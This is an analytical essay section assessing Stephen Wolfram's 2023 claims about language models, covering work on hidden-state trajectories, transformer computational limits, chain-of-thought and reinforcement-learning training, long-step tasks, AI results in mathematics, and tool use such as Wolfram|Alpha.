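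Futrell and Hahn (2025) give a reason to expect language to be simple in one measurable way. In *Linguistic Structure from a Bottleneck on Sequential Information Processing*, they study predictive information, which is the amount of information that the past of a sequence carries about its future:

E = I(past; future)

A low value means that a listener or speaker needs to keep track of little to predict what comes next as well as possible. In simulations, codes that minimised E broke messages into parts resembling words and phrases. The sounds, word forms, word order and meanings of real languages also had lower values than artificially rearranged versions. These results support the idea that language is organised to be easy to process in sequence. But a language that requires little memory at each moment can still have a vast vocabulary full of exceptions, so a low value does not imply a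 small set of rules.

A short list of laws describing language would show that it is simpler than it seems. Wolfram proposed looking for such a list by studying the numbers inside the model and by writing the laws by hand.

### Semantic laws of motion

Wolfram treats the text's embedding as a point in space that moves as the text grows. He asks whether "semantic laws of motion" govern its path, as physical laws govern a planet's. When he plotted the most likely next words at one step, they fanned out in a fairly definite direction. But a plot of 40 steps looked to him "like a mess". He suggested that better coordinates might reveal something simple, such as geodesics, the straightest possible paths through a curved space. One reader commented that a flat picture of a space with about 12,000 dimensions could easily hide a pattern.

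Researchers have since measured two kinds of motion. *Chaos in reason* (2026) calls a path "vertical" if it follows one token through the layers in a single forward pass. Wolfram's plots instead show movement from each token to the next.

The simplest law found so far concerns vertical motion. Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, cut Thoreau's *Walden* into thousands of 50-token pieces and passed them through a GPT-2 model with 24 layers. They tracked the numbers for each piece's last token. The paths formed a tight bundle, and about 256 of the 1,024 dimensions were enough to recover most of the model's predictions. A short equation described the bundle:

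x(t + τ) ≈ R(t + τ) Λ(t, τ) R(t)ᵀ x(t) + w(t, τ)

Here x(t) is the position after layer t, R and Λ rotate and stretch the whole bundle, and w is random noise whose variance grows exponentially with depth. Nearly the same equation worked for Llama 2. It also worked for Mistral 7B and small Llama 3.2 models, except at the last layer, but it did not work for a GPT-2 with random weights.

This is a law of motion, but hardly a semantic one, because strings of random tokens followed a path close to that of real sentences, though the two groups remained distinguishable. Sarfati and colleagues suggest that the meaning lies in each text's deviation from the average path, and their equation treats that deviation as noise.

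Researchers usually measure how straight a path is from token to token by the angle between successive steps. A straight path has an angle of zero, while points scattered independently in a space of many dimensions give about 120 degrees. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) found that paths in Gemma-2-27B became straighter in the middle layers when the model processed stories. Shuffling the tokens weakened the effect. When the model had to infer a task from a few question-and-answer examples, paths straightened only where the format repeated, and the straightening was unrelated to whether the model succeeded. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the model has several mechanisms and no universal one.

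Where paths do straighten, the effect on prediction is small. King and colleagues found that models are more uncertain about the next token where the path bends more sharply, but the correlation peaked at about 0.15, so curvature accounts for only about 2% of the variation in uncertainty. Curvature does seem to play a causal role, since nudging the internal numbers within the plane of the path changed the uncertainty, while nudging them in unrelated directions had no effect. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) attributes this short-range continuity to the way people plan what they say, which leaves a pattern in text that models learn by predicting it.

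Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, found that logic had a clearer effect. They took 30 patterns of logical argument, each with 8 to 16 steps, and had GPT-5 write them out on 20 topics and in four languages. They then compared the paths these texts produced in Qwen and Llama models. Positions depended mainly on the language, but the bends in the path depended more on the logic. The correlation between bends was 0.46 to 0.58 for texts with the same argument, against 0.10 to 0.17 for texts that shared only a topic or a language. Shuffling the steps reduced the correlation for texts with the same argument to 0.02.

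This result is the closest of these to what Wolfram had in mind, but it shows that paths resemble each other and does not predict where a path goes next. Texts built on the same argument may also have words such as "if" and "therefore" at the same steps, which could explain part of the similarity. The models only read these texts, whereas Wolfram was asking about the text a model writes.

His guess about geodesics has returned as a formal proposal. Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *Semantic Tube Prediction*, hypothesise that token sequences follow geodesics that are nearly straight over short stretches. They added a penalty to training for bends in the path:

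1 − cos(h_t − h_r, h_r − h_s)

where h_s, h_r and h_t are the model's internal numbers at three successive points in the text. With this penalty, a Llama model matched the accuracy of normal training while using a sixteenth of the data. The test was narrow, however: they fine-tuned an existing model on a single synthetic dataset, in which it turns English descriptions into search patterns for text. They also found that ordinary training does not remove the bends by itself. If so, the right coordinates would not show ChatGPT "following geodesics", as Wolfram hoped. Straight paths would be something that developers have to impose.

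It is also unclear whether the space is flat. Wolfram saw a "hint of flatness" in the way pairs of related words lined up in his plots. Grover, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Text Has Curvature* that inference about meaning in real text is not flat. They define curvature from the words themselves rather than a model's embeddings, so their result does not directly contradict his plots, but it gives no reason to expect the underlying geometry to be simple.

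### Semantic grammar

The second route is to construct a semantic grammar, which does not require decoding a network. Such a grammar would exclude sentences like Wolfram's example "Inquisitive electrons eat blue theories for fish", which obeys English syntax but means nothing. It would do this by sorting words into finer categories than nouns and verbs. One category might be objects that keep their identity wherever they are, and one rule might be that objects can move. The grammar would allow "The elephant traveled to the Moon" because the sentence makes sense, even though it is false.

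Wolfram wants a "symbolic discourse language" to express such meanings precisely, which would extend the Wolfram Language to everyday statements. In 2023, the Wolfram Language could represent the "two pounds of apples" in "I bought two pounds of apples", but not "I bought". The new language would also need rules of inference, for example that an object which moves from A to B and then to C has moved from A to C. Wolfram thinks a model like ChatGPT could then use this language to calculate whether its own statements were correct.

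Wolfram had already set out this plan in *Computational Law, Symbolic Discourse and the AI Constitution* (2016), so ChatGPT's success gave him a new argument for an existing project. He does not appear to have released such a language since. He says that little has been done on the underlying categories since Aristotle, but this overlooks substantial later work. Around 1970 the logician Richard Montague gave formal rules for deriving the meanings of English sentences from those of their words. The Cyc project, begun in 1984, spent decades entering common-sense knowledge by hand in a logical language. It accumulated millions of statements without approaching the fluency of a language model, which is a reason to doubt that the list of rules will be short.

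### The August 2024 essay

Eighteen months later, Wolfram again examined how neural networks work internally in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, and a book version followed in 2025. He replaced neural networks with much simpler systems so that he could draw every step. One is a grid of black and white cells in which each cell follows one of two fixed rules. To train it, he switched the rule at one randomly chosen place and kept the change unless it made the result worse. In one test, the goal was a pattern that dies out after exactly 50 steps.

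The method worked, but most of its solutions were intricate and had no recognisable mechanism. A person could construct a simple solution by placing the second rule at a single well-chosen spot, but the random search normally missed it. Wolfram compares the process to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around. He concludes that machine learning picks out complicated computations that happen to give the right results, and that we should not expect a general account of how a trained system works. He allows an exception for "pockets" of computational reducibility, where regularities might still support simple laws.

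If trained networks generally have no readable mechanism, the laws of language that Wolfram hoped for in 2023 are unlikely to emerge from plots of the networks' internal numbers, unless they lie in one of the pockets of computational reducibility. The other route, writing a semantic grammar by hand, is unaffected. Wolfram recalls suspecting that the success of language models points to undiscovered regularities in language, and he does not withdraw the suspicion.

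But Wolfram's 2024 essay weakens the reasoning behind that suspicion. In 2023, he held that networks like ChatGPT's are built to limit computational irreducibility to make them trainable, so their success suggested that the task was simple. He later found that training probably uses irreducible processes even for very simple problems. If so, a network's success at writing would show that some computation of limited depth produces good text, but not that anyone could restate that computation as a few laws.

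Wolfram may also be too pessimistic about finding mechanisms we can understand. He bases his view on small systems trained by random changes, not on language models, and Anthropic's work on planned rhymes found parts that people can understand in at least one language model.

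## The claim that such networks cannot do deep computation

Wolfram accepts that a big enough network might do whatever people can do by "immediate human thinking", but argues that it could not do nontrivial mathematics or computational science on its own. Because ChatGPT's forward pass has no loops, it cannot repeat an operation until some condition is met. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, for example, keeps dividing until the remainder is zero, and how many divisions that takes depends on the two numbers.

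Wolfram argues that adding loops would not solve the problem, because the more a system can compute, the harder it is to train. Training depends on predicting how a small change to a weight will affect the answer. If the change passes through a long irreducible computation, its effect is unpredictable, and the slope of the loss is no useful guide to adjusting the weight. An engineer could build a system like rule 30 into a network, but training could not adjust that system's internal workings. Wolfram concludes that the network must use an ordinary computational system as a tool.

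Wolfram expected ChatGPT to handle simple syllogisms but fail at more sophisticated formal logic, as it failed at matching long runs of parentheses. He also wrote that giving the model rules in a prompt for a "deep" computation with many irreducible steps "just won't work". The model could memorise the answers to particular cases, but there would soon be too many to memorise.

Wolfram noticed the "outer loop" in which ChatGPT rereads its own text, but he treats it as a qualification and does not ask how much a model could compute by writing down intermediate results. Other researchers had already studied this question. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to write such results on a "scratchpad", which made them better at long addition and at predicting the output of short programs. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*,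 Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) instead put worked examples in the prompt, which raised the share of school word problems that Google's PaLM model solved from 18% to 57%.

### One pass and many passes

Merrill and Sabharwal made the argument about loops precise in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, first posted in July 2022, seven months before the essay. They proved that a circuit of constant depth can reproduce anything a transformer computes in one forward pass. The circuit's gates can count their inputs, and the circuit may grow wider as the text gets longer, but its longest path stays the same length.

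Some tasks seem to need more depth as the input grows. Suppose a prompt lists a series of shuffles of five cups and asks for the final order of the cups. Each shuffle acts on the result of the one before. Most complexity theorists believe that no constant-depth circuit of reasonable size can find the final order for lists of every length. If they are right, no transformer can do so in one pass.

The tradeoff in the title resembles Wolfram's. A transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, which makes training on trillions of tokens practical. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any design with this advantage will have similar limits. Their version is better supported than Wolfram's but narrower, because it applies only to a single pass.

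*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), published eight months after the essay, shows how much a model gains by writing before it answers. Let n be the length of the question. Writing roughly log n tokens adds little, while roughly n tokens are enough to keep track of the cups. If the number of tokens can grow as any polynomial in n, such as n² or n³, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which is the usual definition of solving a problem efficiently. The theorem assumes a slightly idealised transformer, and it proves only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them.

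### Rule 30, one lookup at a time

Rule 30 shows how a model can carry out a computation that has no shortcut. Grown from a single cell, its first row has one cell, its second three and its third five, so the first 100 rows contain

1 + 3 + 5 + … + 199 = 100² = 10,000 cells.

Suppose a prompt gives the rule's table of eight patterns and asks for the middle cell of row 100. If the rule has no shortcut, a network with a fixed number of layers can work through only a limited number of rows in one pass. But it can write the rows out. If it pads every row with zeros to 199 cells and adds a line break, each row takes 200 tokens. The cell above the one it is writing is always 200 tokens back, and that cell's neighbours are 201 and 199 tokens back. Attention heads can fetch tokens from fixed distances, and a fully connected layer can store the eight patterns.

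The third row is 1 1 0 0 1. To write the fourth, the model makes these lookups:

| Three cells above | 001 | 011 | 110 | 100 | 001 | 010 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cell | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After 20,000 tokens, the network has written row 100 and can read off the answer. It has skipped no steps, so the example is consistent with irreducibility, which only rules out shortcuts.

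The remaining questions are how reliable the model is and how much computation it needs. If it gets each cell wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the chance that all 10,000 are right is (1 − ε)^10,000. This is about 0.005% for one error in 1,000 cells, 37% for one in 10,000 and 90% for one in 100,000. Even a single wrong cell matters in Rule 30, because it changes at least one cell in every later row.

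Speed is a better argument for tools. The first million rows contain a trillion cells. At 100 tokens a second, a model would need more than 300 years to write them, while an ordinary program could compute them within minutes.

### Training on written reasoning

Wolfram's tradeoff is about training, so showing that suitable weights exist does not refute it. Malach's *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors Are Universal Learners* (2023) comes closer by proving that even a very simple next-token predictor can learn to approximate any function that a computer can compute efficiently, provided the training text shows the intermediate steps. The model then has to learn only one easy step at a time. For example, a model trained on printed rows of rule 30 has to learn eight patterns and does not have to learn directly how row 1 determines row 100.

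Most text omits many of the steps, so developers now also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first well-known model trained this way to reason in text. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model makes several attempts at a problem with a known answer, and a program gives each attempt a reward r of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each attempt i then gets a score relative to the group:

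A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

If one attempt out of four is right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right attempt scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right attempt more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. DeepSeek trained one model this way without showing it any worked solutions. Its accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71%, and its written reasoning grew much longer.

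This avoids the obstacle Wolfram described. The model carries out the whole computation, however irregular, and the program checks only the result. Training needs calculus only within each forward pass, to adjust the probability of a token given the text before it. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing. But a model that sometimes succeeds can learn to succeed more often, so the tradeoff does not hold for models that write out their reasoning.

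Wolfram has not accepted this. In a 2025 livestream (*Future of Science Technology QA October 31 2025 Transcript*), he repeated that "what computes more is harder to train". He described chain of thought as one of several incremental engineering improvements and said language models, like people, cannot run code in their heads.

### How long models can keep going

Experiments from the same year show that models could run simple procedures for some time before making a mistake. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number, and had them keep a running total as particular words came up. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Models that did not reason in text soon lost track, and having their earlier mistakes in the text made further ones more likely. Models trained to reason largely avoided this. GPT-5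 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single response.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple found a sharper limit in *The Illusion of Thinking*. One of their puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, where moving a stack of n disks from one peg to another takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Reasoning models solved small towers but failed almost completely by about ten disks, which take at least 1,023 moves. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt made little difference. The puzzle is close to the test in Wolfram's second forecast, and the results support him for the models of early 2025. Critics replied that the largest puzzles needed more text than the models were allowed to write, and that the models could easily write a program that printed the right moves.

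Later in 2025, Meyerson and colleagues solved a tower of 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, they describe asking a small model for one move at a time and repeating each question until one answer led by a set number of votes, k. With two possible answers and independent errors, the chance that the wrong one wins is

1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^k)

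where p is the chance that a single vote is right. If p is 99% and k is 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a million times. A model that was right about each cell of rule 30 only 99% of the time would almost never complete 10,000 cells correctly. With this kind of voting, it would do so about 99% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues used an ordinary program to count the votes and pass the position along, so their result shows what a model can do with a very simple tool.

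All these models are more than a year old, so the figures understate what current models can do. But long mechanical work may still be a relative weakness. In *Science Technology QA for Kids and others LIVESTREAM April 10 2026 Transcript* (2026), Wolfram describes a proof he found by computer in 2000 that a single short axiom is enough for logic. The proof has about 120 steps, or some 80,000 if every intermediate result is written out. He had tried without success to get AI systems to make sense of parts of it, and no person has understood it either.

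### Results in mathematics

Wolfram gave nontrivial mathematics as a "big example" of what networks could not do without tools, but later results count against this claim. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry performed at silver-medal level on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (Avigad, 2026, *The Future of Mathematics*). AlphaProof depended on Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can check step by step.

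By the 2025 Olympiad, this was no longer necessary. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 of 42 points, enough for gold. OpenAI said its model had no tools or internet access. Google DeepMind said its model worked in ordinary language throughout and kept to the contestants' time limit. Olympiad proofs require far more than syllogisms, so these results also contradict the forecast about formal logic.

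Language models moved on to research problems in 2026. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write in *Mathematics of the Future* that the models can now produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no human help. In September, OpenAI's agents solved a long-standing problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians were finding the proof very hard to follow, according to Landymore (2026) in *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved One of the*.

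On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). The Xena Project, in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), found that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. Tools therefore helped check many of the results, but this doesn't show whether the model also ran programs while looking for the proofs.

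Later that month, models from OpenAI and Anthropic each disproved the exponential time hypothesis, as reported in AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). Many theorists had relied on the hypothesis, which held, roughly, that the time needed to solve a standard type of logic puzzle must grow exponentially with the number of variables. The result is a reason not to treat a process as irreducible just because nobody has found a shortcut, though it does not show that rule 30 has one.

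The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, clearly involved a tool. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on the proof with the company's model Claude and announced it on 20 November. The formal proof in Lean, which he published the same day, runs to 17 million lines, according to Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*. No person could check a proof of that length line by line, so confidence in it rests on an ordinary program. This supports Wolfram's argument about reliability, but a checker only verifies a proof that someone or something else has supplied.

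To reconcile such successes with his theory, Wolfram said in the April livestream that irreducibility rarely causes trouble in the mathematics people do, because they choose problems with a rich conceptual structure. Programs have no such structure, so proofs about them are much harder. This is plausible, but it means mathematics was a poor example of the limit he described in 2023.

He also raised a problem with proof checkers. He had used AI tools to formalize an existing proof that a very simple system can act as a universal computer. The tools produced a formal proof, but he could not tell whether it proved the right thing. A program has to be translated into a form the simple system can run, and if the translation does the real computing, the proof does not show that the system itself is universal. This is less of a worry for the Riemann hypothesis, which takes only a few lines to state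 in Lean.

### Wolfram|Alpha and other tools

The March 2023 plugin implemented the proposal in the book's second part. ChatGPT could now send Wolfram's servers a question in English or Wolfram Language code and use the result in its answer. To find 3 to the power 73, it only had to recognise that the question called for a calculation.

Wolfram's brother Conrad, who runs the company's European side, reported that ChatGPT with the plugin scored 96% on a British A-level mathematics paper, taken at about age 18. He notes in *Support The Right Advanced Mathematics Education, Don't Cut It Off* that ChatGPT alone scored 43%. These figures cover a single exam and come from an interested party.

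Davis and Aaronson ran a more careful test between June and August 2023, described in *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter Plug-ins on Math and Science Problems*. Code Interpreter was OpenAI's own plugin, which let the model write and run Python. They wrote 105 new problems at high-school and college level, of which 53 needed no calculation and 52 had numerical answers. Both plugins significantly improved GPT-4's performance, and Davis and Aaronson put the combined systems at about the level of a middling undergraduate. Many of the remaining failures occurred because GPT-4 could not put a problem into a form the plugin could handle.

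Wolfram relaunched the idea on 23 February 2026 in *Making Wolfram Tech Available as a Foundation Tool for LLM Systems*. He calls the 2023 plugin "a modest but good start" and says language models are still "not about deep computation". His new Foundation Tool writes and runs Wolfram Language code for each request and adds the result to the material the model is working with. Developers can connect it to their own systems through a common standard for linking models to outside software, or buy access to a language model already combined with it.

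Wolfram was right that language models would use ordinary programs for exact work. Today's agents routinely write code, run it and correct it when it fails. Avigad describes systems for mathematics that combine language models with proof checkers and with programs that solve logical constraints. But Wolfram's claim that his own products were "uniquely suitable" has not held up, since agents mostly use general programming languages such as Python. In Wolfram|Alpha's *computational knowledge and the future of pure mathematics* (2014), he had proposed extending the Wolfram Language to the abstract objects of pure mathematics, but AI systems now write formal proofs mostly in Lean.

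Some systems also check their own work. Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia generates, verifies and revises its solutions in natural language, according to The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’*.

### Wolfram's view in September 2026

In *What's the Future for Pure Math Research in the Age of AI?*, Wolfram (2026) responds to the suggestion that mathematics no longer needs people. He finds AI most useful for searching mathematical knowledge by theme. A model has in effect read millions of papers, compared with the hundreds a mathematician may have read. It can also connect results that nobody has put together and try a great many combinations with little effort.

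But he argues that mathematics is great above all because of its questions, which come from human imagination. He compares the present alarm with the reaction to Mathematica in 1988. The program took over symbolic integration, and mathematicians went on to do more advanced work. The argument is strongest when combined with a point from his October 2025 livestream, that a search can turn up endless theorems that mathematicians would find uninteresting. Proving more of them does not determine which are worth having, because that depends on what people want to understand.

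The recent results fit this view fairly well. Frank (2026), in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, points out that people gave the models the problems and the history of earlier work on them. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes human researchers as setting the agenda and supplying the initial strategies. Understanding AI interviewed more than 20 mathematicians for *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. Many were optimistic about their own work, and even those who expected AI to overtake them denied that mathematics would then be "solved".

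However, this differs from Wolfram's 2023 claim that networks could not do nontrivial mathematics without a tool. He now argues that people should choose which mathematics to do. Computational irreducibility does not support the new claim, and his earlier theory counts against it, because he held that networks are good at human-like judgements, and deciding which theorems mathematicians will find interesting is a judgement of that kind. In October 2025, Wolfram hoped that a language model might one day make this judgement, though he said that it had not really happened yet. If models do become able to choose good questions, the case for leaving that choice to people will have to rest on whom mathematics is for.
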